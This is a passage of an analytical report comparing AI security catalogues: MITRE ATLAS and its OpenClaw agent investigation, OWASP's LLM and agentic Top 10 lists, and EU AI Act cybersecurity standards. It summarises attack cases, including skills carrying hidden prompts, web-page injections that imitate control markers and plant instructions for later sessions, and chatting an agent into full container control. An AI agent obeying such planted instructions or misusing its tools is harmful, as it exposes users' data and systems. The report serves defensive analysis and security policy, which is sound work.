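ATLAS gained 35 techniques in the eight months to May 2026, almost as many as the 36 it had gained in the previous four years. MITRE had more contributors, released updates more often and was dividing one subject, agents, into finer parts, so the increase does not show that attacks multiplied at the same rate. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a single project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The number of tactics was 16 in both June 2021 and May 2026, although it varied in between. Compared with 2021, the catalogue has grown mainly by recording new ways for attackers to pursue much the same aims.

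### How an entry gets in

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study. In 2020, MITRE asked that a case study meet three conditions. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system, the target had to be a commercial system in use, and the person submitting the case study needed permission to share the details.

Companies can contribute to ATLAS more directly through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with member organisations. In 2024, the centre started a project called Secure AI to expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, most of which buy security products and some of which sell them. The contributors include banks such as JPMorganChase and Lloyds, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, Siemens, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike.

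Members have contributed evidence as well as new categories. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton collected material to illustrate membership inference, which ATLAS already listed. Colter and colleagues describe one example, in which researchers spent $200 on queries to recover more than 10,000 pieces of training data from ChatGPT, then used membership inference to separate real training data from text the model had made up. The bank Standard Chartered drew attention to attackers who modify a downloadable model to disable its safeguards, a method missing from the misuse row of NIST's index.

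ATLAS now changes faster than ATT&CK, the catalogue it imitates, which MITRE updates roughly every six months. MITRE asks ATT&CK contributors to check that no existing technique already covers their example, and it uses many submissions to strengthen old entries instead of creating new ones. This check matters for any catalogue that counts its entries, because giving a familiar attack a new name makes the catalogue longer but not more useful.

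In September 2025, MITRE added a field called "technique maturity", which records how strong the evidence for a technique is. It has three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a realistic test, such as a red team exercise, in which hired testers play the attacker.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

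The OpenClaw investigation, published in February 2026, has examples of the upper two levels. MITRE (2026) rated stealing data through an agent's tools as realized, but destroying data through them as only demonstrated. A company deciding which to guard against first has a reason to start with theft, though the choice also depends on what it would lose in each case.

The maturity field lets ATLAS accept techniques with weaker evidence and label them accordingly. Microsoft and MITRE filled the 2020 matrix with methods they had vetted as effective against systems in use, but a technique can now be included on laboratory evidence alone. Cunningham and Dotter report that the website now sorts the matrix by maturity, so readers can filter for techniques that meet the stricter standard.

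A technique's maturity rating is a poor guide to how often it is used. One incident is enough to make a technique "realized", and further incidents do not change the rating. The rating also depends on victims and investigators making incidents public, so an attack that companies routinely keep secret could stay at "demonstrated" for years.

### Categories from a company that sells protection

Of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025, 14 came from a collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had already published its own open catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, and worked with MITRE to adapt parts of it. These 14 made up one in eight of all the techniques and sub-techniques then in ATLAS.

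These entries describe the steps an attacker can take to exploit an agent. The attacker finds out which tools the agent has and which events trigger it, takes passwords from its configuration files, alters those files to make lasting changes, and has the agent send out data. Zenity helped add five more techniques in the first update of 2026. It also contributed a case study of SesameOp, in which attackers used an OpenAI API to pass commands to a compromised system, which made their traffic look like ordinary AI use.

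Zenity has a commercial interest in how buyers use ATLAS. In its account of the 2026 update, it writes that security leaders increasingly check whether vendors match their detection tools to ATLAS techniques, and calls this "a procurement signal". A vendor that proposes categories based on its own research will probably have products that fit them, which gives it an advantage when customers compare products against the list.

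How a contributor divides a subject into entries can also affect the comparison. Zenity suggests that organisations measure their progress by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that their monitoring covers. Discovering an agent's configuration is one technique with three sub-techniques, so a product that watches configuration files could claim four entries, or one if only techniques are counted. Neither figure measures how well the product works. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study by MITRE's research centre of 144 detection rules, shows that in ATT&CK, too, matching a rule to a technique reveals little about the rule's depth or quality.

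The categories may still be sound. Companies that protect agents see the agents' weaknesses early, and few other organisations have the staff to document them. The definitions don't mention Zenity's products, Zenity's original matrix is open to anyone, and MITRE adapted the entries before publishing them. Clancy argued in 2020 that organisations would share real cases only with a neutral party they could trust, and offered MITRE as that party. MITRE's neutrality is a reasonable safeguard, but outsiders could assess it more easily if they could also see which proposals MITRE rejected and why.

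A better test is whether the categories are useful for attacks that other people discover. Zenity illustrates one of its 2026 techniques, "AI Agent Clickbait", with a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent obeys hidden instructions on a supplier's web page. The example explains the idea but isn't evidence that attackers use the technique.

### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE had a chance to apply the new agent techniques in early 2026, when OpenClaw was spreading quickly and researchers kept finding ways to take it over. MITRE examined four cases from 25 January to 3 February and published its report on 9 February.

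In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services from a configuration file, then type requests into the chat window until the agent gave them full control of the container, the sealed-off area where it ran.

The second case concerned "skills", add-ons that OpenClaw users download from a shared registry. Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, which could then run any code they chose on the user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

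The third was the one-click attack. In the fourth, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, put an indirect prompt injection on a web page. The injection imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, and the agent ran a script without asking the user. The script planted instructions that the agent would read again in later sessions, so the attacker could keep sending it new orders.

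MITRE broke each case into ATLAS techniques and drew the results as a single graph, with paths leading from one technique to the next. It then looked for recurring techniques. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. A defence placed where many paths meet should stop more attacks than one placed on a single path.

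Frequency is only a rough guide to chokepoints, though. A step is a chokepoint if attackers cannot get around it, and a common step may just be the easiest of several options. Prompt injection was among the most common techniques, but the one-click attack did not use it, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped that attack. Four cases are also a small sample, and researchers had chosen which ones to look for and report. MITRE's results are a sensible starting point for defending OpenClaw, but they can't show which steps attackers in general depend on.

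The report announces "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but its table lists 14 techniques without marking the new ones. Five of the 14, including changing an agent's configuration and poisoning its context, were already in the September 2025 release. Others, such as "Drive-by Compromise" and "Escape to Host", are long-established names in ATT&CK and may have been new only to ATLAS. MITRE also writes that attackers or testers had already used all the techniques elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". OpenClaw probably gave MITRE new combinations and examples of techniques, along with a few additions to the catalogue.

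The table gives some support for Zenity's categories. The five techniques from September 2025 all came from the collaboration with Zenity, and within five months MITRE was using them to describe attacks found by others, including HiddenLayer. The evidence would be stronger if someone outside MITRE had matched the attacks to the techniques, since analysts tend to use the labels they already have.

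MITRE had no mitigation for three of the 14 techniques: getting a user to open a malicious link, changing the agent's configuration, and escaping from the sealed-off area. It marked these entries "Still Under Investigation". All three techniques are steps in the one-click attack.

OpenClaw's developers have adopted ATLAS themselves. According to OpenClaw, volunteers can report a threat without knowing ATLAS, and the project's maintainers match it to a technique during review. The people who repair the software and the analysts who defend it can then look up the same entry. The consultancy Thoughtworks is more cautious. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS for thinking through threats to a new system, but rates it "Assess", meaning worth exploring.

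### Does a catalogue of known attacks come too late?

ATLAS requires evidence for the attacks it lists, so it can't include attacks that nobody has seen yet. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats from ATLAS, the research literature and a database of AI incidents, including several that ATLAS did not cover.

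The delay has two parts: the time before anyone discovers and reports an attack, and the time MITRE then takes to add it. An example of the first is ShadowRay, a campaign against users of Ray, a program for running AI work across many computers. Colter and colleagues report that attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing access check to steal data and computing power, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. Security scans did not cover the flaw because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or an intended feature. ATLAS had no case study of the campaign until 2024, after the damage was done.

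MITRE has greatly shortened the second part. It published the OpenClaw report six days after the latest of the four cases and now updates the catalogue monthly, though neither change would have exposed ShadowRay sooner.

Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI centre, argued in the 2020 interview for relying on evidence. He said people who try to imagine every possible weakness will "never get anywhere". A security team can investigate only so many alerts, and speculative entries take time away from attacks that have already worked. Evidence also shows the steps of an attack, which a team must know to write a test for it. Cunningham and Dotter, for example, describe scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot, so that defenders can check whether they would notice it.

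The objection is weaker than it looks, because documented attacks include demonstrations by researchers. All four OpenClaw cases were such demonstrations, and they were enough for MITRE to publish techniques and advice. ATLAS lags behind research, but it can still describe an attack before criminals use it if researchers look in the right places and publish what they find. The maturity field also lets MITRE add a laboratory result early without presenting it as a proven danger.

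The requirement for evidence is a bigger problem for someone designing a new kind of system, whose weaknesses no one has had a chance to exploit. An empty cell in the matrix may mean that an attack is impossible, or only that nobody has tried it. The catalogue's boundary with ATT&CK is also shifting, because the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added its own AI-related techniques.

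## The OWASP Top 10 lists: risks ranked by vote and by incident record

ATLAS lists more than a hundred techniques but gives developers little guidance on which to deal with first. OWASP, a non-profit community, provides that guidance in short ranked lists. Its best-known Top 10 covers web applications, and since 2023 it has published another for applications built on large language models. In the August 2026 edition, OWASP ranked the risks partly by recorded incidents for the first time.

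The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), which sells security testing for AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. Some readers may have missed the new edition at first. OWASP (2026) dated it 3 August on its resources page, but nine days later the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese developers' site.

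### The ten entries of 2026

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private or secret data reaching people who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | A model with more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires |
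| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, datasets or software from outside suppliers |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with a model or with the data it learns from or looks up |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, interrupts service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong or misleading output that people or programs trust |
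| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Extraction of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in how an application searches stored material for text to give the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it |

Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide by the security company Invicti, calls excessive agency the biggest climber. OWASP attributes excessive agency to three causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. With too much functionality, an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox may also be able to send from it. With too many permissions, it may log in to a database with an account that can delete records. With too much autonomy, it may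 carry out a drastic action without asking anyone.

Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security company, that the entry rose because organisations now use models differently. Most early applications were simple chat windows, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and access to files had become normal. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagreed with the high ranking. He argued that an AI system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it has enough freedom to act, so restricting it may leave an organisation less secure. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, defended restrictions, arguing that permissions behave predictably even when a model does not. The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because a company can let an agent rewrite code freely in a test environment while denying it access to customers'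 records.

Unbounded consumption rose in the ranking as each request became more expensive. One request to an agent can set off hundreds of further operations, so an attacker can impose large costs on a company while spending almost nothing. Limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent this if each one can be very costly, and OWASP now recommends spending caps as well.

Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". Ranks are relative, so an entry can fall even when the risk it describes has grown.

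### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners, hundreds of whom voted on which risks mattered most. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and built classifiers to assign each record to a category. The classifiers had enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records, or 86%.

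The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident record for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders kept the record's weight low because the list is meant to express a consensus, and one unusual year of data could wrongly overturn that consensus. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry "by a tier" when the vote and the record differ widely. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

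The record has several weaknesses. Vulnerability databases include many flaws that no attacker has ever exploited, so some of OWASP's "incidents" are probably just vulnerabilities. A raw count also gives a harmless wrong answer as much weight as the theft of a million customer records. And the 1,075 records that the classifiers could not sort may not be a random sample. Reports of a break-in often describe what the attacker took but not how they got in, so leaving out vague reports would remove more cases from categories defined by a method, such as prompt injection, than from those defined by a result, such as the disclosure of sensitive information.

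### How far a quarter weight can move an entry

The weights alone do not determine the order, because a rule could combine ranks, shares of the vote or some other score. The example below assumes the simplest rule, an average of ranks in which the lowest score comes first:

combined score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the record

All the ranks in this example are invented. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on the incident record alone, so OWASP must have sorted incidents into at least eleven categories, and the example therefore uses eleven risks. The table shows six of them. The other five (D, E, F, J and K) keep the places the voters gave them.

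| Invented risk | Rank in vote | Rank in record | Combined score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 3.50 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2 |
| G | 7 | 10 | 7.75 | 9 |
| H | 8 | 6 | 7.50 | 8 |
| I | 9 | 1 | 7.00 | 7 |

Risk I comes first in the record but climbs only two places. Under this rule, one place in the vote counts as much as three places in the record. To overtake a risk that voters ranked two places higher, a risk needs a lead of more than six places in the record. With eleven risks, the largest possible lead is ten places, so no risk can overtake one that voters ranked four or more places above it.

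Risk I resembles misinformation, which voters placed near the bottom and which also finished seventh. Risk A resembles prompt injection, except that risk A drops to third and prompt injection stayed first. If ranks were averaged, prompt injection could have stayed first only if the runner-up in the vote had come ninth or lower in the incident record. That is hard to reconcile with Invicti's statement that the vote and the record fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second.

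So OWASP probably didn't average ranks. A rule based on shares would preserve a large lead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that prompt injection received 30% of the votes and 2% of the incidents, while sensitive information disclosure received 15% and 20%. The weighted scores would be 23 and 16.25, and prompt injection would stay first. To check the list, an outsider would need the exact formula and both sets of scores as well as the weights.

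Accounts also differ on how strictly OWASP applied the method. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every final rank. Invicti writes that prompt injection stayed first mainly because the project's leaders had an explanation for its low incident count. If they discounted the incident record for that reason, the record had less than a quarter of the weight in ranking prompt injection, the entry where it conflicted most awkwardly with the vote.

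### Why does the record contain so few prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to effective defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count is low because companies spend money on protection, and the attacks would return if they stopped. Companies may therefore be right to keep spending even when few incidents are recorded.

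The explanation is plausible, but OWASP could have defended prompt injection's first place whatever the record contained, because it could have cited a high count as evidence that the risk was real and it attributes a low count to people fighting the risk. The explanation also fits poorly with other evidence from the same project. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now regarded as inevitable, and that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, many attempts should succeed. Companies could still avoid incidents by limiting what a fooled model can reach, which is OWASP's main recommendation. But the record also supports a high rank for excessive agency, which suggests that many companies have not imposed those limits.

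Labelling could produce the same gap. Eric describes an OWASP diagram that arranges the ten entries as ways into a system, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and final impacts. One attack can involve all three. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and an assistant then sends out private files, the case might fit prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that assigned only one category to a report about the stolen files would probably choose disclosure.

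The choice of databases also matters because both vulnerability databases and databases of AI harms can miss prompt injection. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular products, which the developers can usually fix. Prompt injection affects almost any application that reads untrusted text, and a developer may treat it as a known limitation of language models rather than a new flaw to report. Databases of AI harms depend on somebody noticing the harm and making it public, but the victim of a successful injection may see only that an assistant gave bad advice.

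Voters may also overestimate the risk of prompt injection. Attackers with a stolen password have little need to plant instructions for a language model. Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of the list, so they may partly be repeating a familiar answer, which would fit the survey by Grosse and colleagues. The low incident count is even more surprising because OWASP's definition includes input from legitimate users who change a model's behaviour by accident.

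Each explanation predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Good defences | Poorly defended companies suffer many more successful injections than well-defended ones that face as many attempts |
| Labelling | Analysts who record the method and the result separately find many injections filed under other headings |
| Gaps in public databases | Injections make up a larger share of companies' confidential incident reports than of public ones |
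| Overestimated risk | Logs show few serious attempts, even against poorly defended applications |

The labelling explanation would be the easiest to test, since OWASP already has the 6,639 records. Several people could classify the same random sample, which would also show how often they disagreed. Testing the other explanations would require data that companies rarely publish. Several explanations may be true at once, and prompt injection may well deserve first place. But the low count is weak evidence about how dangerous prompt injection is, and even weaker evidence that defences are working.

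### Misinformation, near the top of the record

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list. OWASP attributes the gap to voters thinking of a chatbot that misleads its user, whereas a model's answers now often feed directly into other software. In a hypothetical case from Invicti, an assistant reviewing code invents a flaw and files an urgent report, which an engineer spends three hours investigating. An agent with permission to change the live system might itself have acted on the invented flaw.

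This danger is real, but the high count does not show that such chains of errors are common. To show that, the classifiers would have had to separate answers that only misled a reader from those that triggered a harmful action. Wrong answers are easy to notice and need no attacker, so a database of AI harms will probably collect many of them. The vote and the incident count may also have measured different things. A security specialist asked about the most critical risks may put rare but severe attacks first, while a count ranks frequent errors highly even when each does little damage. A measure of total harm would need both the number of incidents and the damage each one did.

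Voters may also doubt that misinformation is a security problem. NIST's taxonomy includes only risks that involve an adversary, so it leaves out most of what OWASP lists under misinformation. A company that adopts OWASP's list therefore makes its security team responsible for some failures that NIST would classify as reliability problems.

The 2025 ranking used only the vote, while the 2026 ranking also used the incident record. That change alone could have moved misinformation from ninth to seventh, so the rise does not show that misinformation grew between the two editions. A fair comparison would use only the two votes until there are two years of incident records.

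### When a category changes its name or number

The 2025 list had an entry called "System Prompt Leakage". The system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. OWASP renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and extended it to other hidden material, including descriptions of the tools a model can use, workflow criteria and policy documents that the application retrieves. An attacker who knows, for example, that an assistant has a refund tool and how it decides whether to approve refunds can write a much better prompt injection. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden context.

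The wider category makes sense for design, but counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Suppose a company recorded 20 system prompt leaks in 2025 and 18 in 2026, when it also recorded nine leaks of tool descriptions and three of policy documents. Its total for the category would appear to rise by 50%, from 20 to 30, although system prompt leaks fell by 10%. If the company had previously logged leaked policy documents as sensitive information disclosure, that category would appear to improve only because those leaks were now counted elsewhere.

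OWASP treats the exposure of passwords in the hidden context as a disclosure of sensitive information in its own right, so one leak can count under two headings. A company can keep its figures comparable by applying the new categories to old cases, but only if it recorded exactly what leaked and not just the category name.

The identifiers cause similar trouble because OWASP numbers its entries by rank. "LLM06" meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and now means unbounded consumption. Respan recommends recording the edition alongside the number, as in "LLM06:2026". NIST's identifiers do not depend on rank, so NIST need not renumber an attack when its importance changes.

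OWASP has also merged entries. Model theft, a separate category in the 2023 list, is now part of unbounded consumption. A company that sees a rise in that category cannot tell from the total whether attackers are running up its bills or copying its model. In 2026, OWASP chose not to add narrow categories because they would have fragmented the list. It put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards under data and model poisoning.

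### The separate list for agents

OWASP published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP calls the agent list its 2026 edition, so "OWASP's 2026 list" can refer to either document. The agent list came out before OWASP began weighting its rankings by incident data.

| Number | Entry | What goes wrong |
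|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits the agent's accounts or permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, add-on or other component from outside is compromised |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that it should not run |
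| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted material distorts the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose |

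In the 2026 language model list, OWASP distinguishes that list from its agent list for the first time. The language model list applies when a model is a component inside an application, such as a feature that summarises customer reviews. The agent list applies when the model can act, with tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions, and the ability to cause effects elsewhere. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes the same division as one between a model layer and an execution layer.

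The HiddenLayer attack on OpenClaw used a script and planted instructions for later sessions, and it falls on the actor side by all three tests. An analyst could record it as goal hijacking, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning. But it also fits the first and third entries of the language model list, because it began with a prompt injection and did damage because OpenClaw had wide permissions.

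Many products fall between the two. For example, an assistant that can search a company's files but change nothing has a tool but little power to act. OWASP acknowledges that many incidents are borderline and advises developers to read both lists. Like the repeated entries in NIST's index, this overlap is better suited to planning than to statistics.

Excessive agency is hard to place in this division. Its three causes all concern what a model can do, which seems to describe an actor more than a component, and the entry refers readers to the agent list. Yet damage from agents is OWASP's main reason for moving it up to third on the language model list. If a future edition of that list left incidents involving agents to the agent list, excessive agency might fall sharply in the ranking even if it remained just as dangerous.

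### Sponsors, voters and project leaders

OWASP started a sponsorship programme for its language model project in November 2024, with Gold, Silver and Corporate levels. In September 2026, it announced F5 and WitnessAI as Gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver sponsors, and promoted an expanded directory of AI security products (OWASP, 2026).

Some of the project's leaders also work for companies that sell security. Wilson is a senior executive at Exabeam, and OWASP identifies Keren Katz, a co-lead of the agent list, as a manager at Tenable. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises readers of Wilson's commentary to keep both of his roles in mind. Zenity, an agent security company that also contributed to ATLAS, has an interest in the outcome as well. Its co-founder Michael Bargury said in OWASP's announcement that excessive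 agency's new rank "tells enterprises where to start".

Companies also use the lists to market products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* explains the agent risks and then how the company's product, Prisma AIRS, addresses them. Palo Alto Networks also contributes to the project.

None of this shows that a sponsor bought or influenced a rank. OWASP needs contributors who know the subject, and many of them work for security companies. Hundreds of people took part, so a single company would have struggled to control the result. A shared bias is more likely, because people who work on stopping a particular attack may sincerely believe that it matters most, and their votes make up most of the score.

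The incident record partly checks whether voters' commercial interests shaped the ranking. It supports the high rank of excessive agency, so those interests alone don't explain that entry. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote, and many companies sell protection against it. OWASP could learn more by asking voters where they work and publishing the ranking with and without the votes of people employed by security vendors. If prompt injection still came first among voters from hospitals, banks and other buyers, commercial interest would look like a much weaker explanation for its rank.

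## European law and international standards: attack names that carry duties

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, is legally binding, whereas NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS and the OWASP lists are voluntary. Article 15 of the Act names several types of attack and requires protection against them in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The meaning of these names can therefore determine whether a company has met its legal obligations.

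### The attacks that Article 15 names

The fifth paragraph of *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, begins with a general duty for high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. The paragraph then lists five kinds of AI-specific threat that providers must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control.

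The table explains each term using a tool that scores job applications. The last column draws on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a retailer's extract from the draft European standard that is meant to supply the detail.

| Term in the Act | Meaning in the Act | Example | Definition in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Someone slips false career records into the data the tool learns from | Also covers data the system reads or looks up in use |
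| Model poisoning | Manipulating ready-made components used in training | The tool's maker builds on a downloaded model that contains a backdoor | Also covers the model's parameters, architecture and training process |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant adjusts a CV's wording until the tool overrates it | Limits adversarial examples to small changes, but defines evasion broadly |
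| Confidentiality attacks | Left undefined | A rival copies the model by sending it thousands of queries | Covers secrets such as training data, parameters and system prompts |
| Model flaws | Left undefined | Applicants discover that the tool favours very long CVs | Weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits |

Four of the five terms in the list describe attacks, but the fifth, a flaw, is a weakness. The draft standard doesn't fully settle whether a flaw is separate from an attack, because its definition of a flaw refers to a weakness that "is exploited", while a note adds that flaws exist independently of any attack.

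Confidentiality attacks fit the list better than they fit the general duty, because someone who works out that a neighbour's record was in the training data has not altered the system's use, outputs or performance. Jailbreaks are harder to place, partly because the list has no equivalent of NIST's misuse heading. A recruiter who uses prompts to get around the tool's limits also may not be an "unauthorised third party", since the recruiter has permission to use the tool.

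The Act also divides the subject differently from researchers, covering errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Machine learning researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", so a company's robustness and security teams could each assume the other was responsible for it. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms to those used in research.

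### Who owes the duty, and from when

Article 15 sets requirements for the system, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An employer that buys the hiring tool is a "deployer", which must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the tool but does not have to design the defences. A deployer that substantially modifies the tool can become a provider. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that fail in these duties.

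These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to National Law Review, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

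The delay happened partly because the standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then the extended one of August 2025.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

The Act requires a provider to guard against data poisoning but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A harmonised standard is meant to provide such detail. The Commission requests the standard from one or more of three European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers that rely on a cited standard are automatically deemed compliant with the corresponding law, as the Commission explained in a reply published by the European Ombudsman. A provider may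 choose another method but must then show that the method meets the Act's requirements.

CEN and CENELEC are jointly writing the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. It follows the structure of the Act's sentence, with separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five named threats, which makes 25 sets. "Detect" means to identify an attack or attempted attack, and "control" means to limit the consequences over time. For data poisoning, a provider might detect suspicious records during training and control the damage by keeping an earlier, clean version of the model in reserve.

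Under the draft, a provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft excludes conventional security, such as protecting servers and passwords, but it does define "model deserialization attack", which covers the model files with hidden code that are hard to place in NIST's taxonomy.

CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft for comment in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, ran its public enquiry until 15 July. iTeh Standards gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, less than 11 months before the rules apply to providers of stand-alone systems. The Commission would then still have to cite the standard. The first standard to be cited, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A similar gap would put the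 citation of the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, about seven and a half months before the deadline.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed delayed AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that drafters will then address the enquiry comments in the next version. If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, a poor definition could take legal effect even if someone had pointed out the problem during the enquiry.

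### ETSI, ISO/IEC and ENISA

Three other bodies have published classifications that a provider can use while it waits, but using them does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

ETSI, which began as a telecommunications standards body, published an AI threat ontology in January 2022 and reissued it as a technical specification in 2025. An ontology defines the things in a field and how they relate. ETSI's covers AI as the system under attack, as the attacker's tool and as part of the defence. It therefore includes some malicious use, which Article 15 does not address.

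ETSI's more practical document is EN 304 223, adopted on 8 December 2025 and published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard has 13 principles across five phases of a system's life (design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life), and most of them specify who is primarily responsible. The attacks appear inside the requirements. For example, developers who train on public data must document its source and how they obtained it, because poisoning is often discovered only after training, if at all. They should record at least the source and the date, so that they can check later whether a reported poisoning affected their data.

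This arrangement helps a manager assign work, because a requirement like "keep an inventory" protects against many attacks at once. It is less useful to an analyst, because the standard has no chapters on individual attacks such as model extraction. ETSI also uses some terms more broadly than the Act does. For example, it defines data poisoning as a type of "adversarial attack", while the Act lists poisoning and adversarial examples separately.

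ISO/IEC 27090 gives organisations of any size that develop or use AI guidance sorted by attack. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, started work on it in 2022. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, dates its publication to 14 October 2026. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, counts at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model stealing and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on what it is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets at risk, so readers can also look up attacks by the assets they own.

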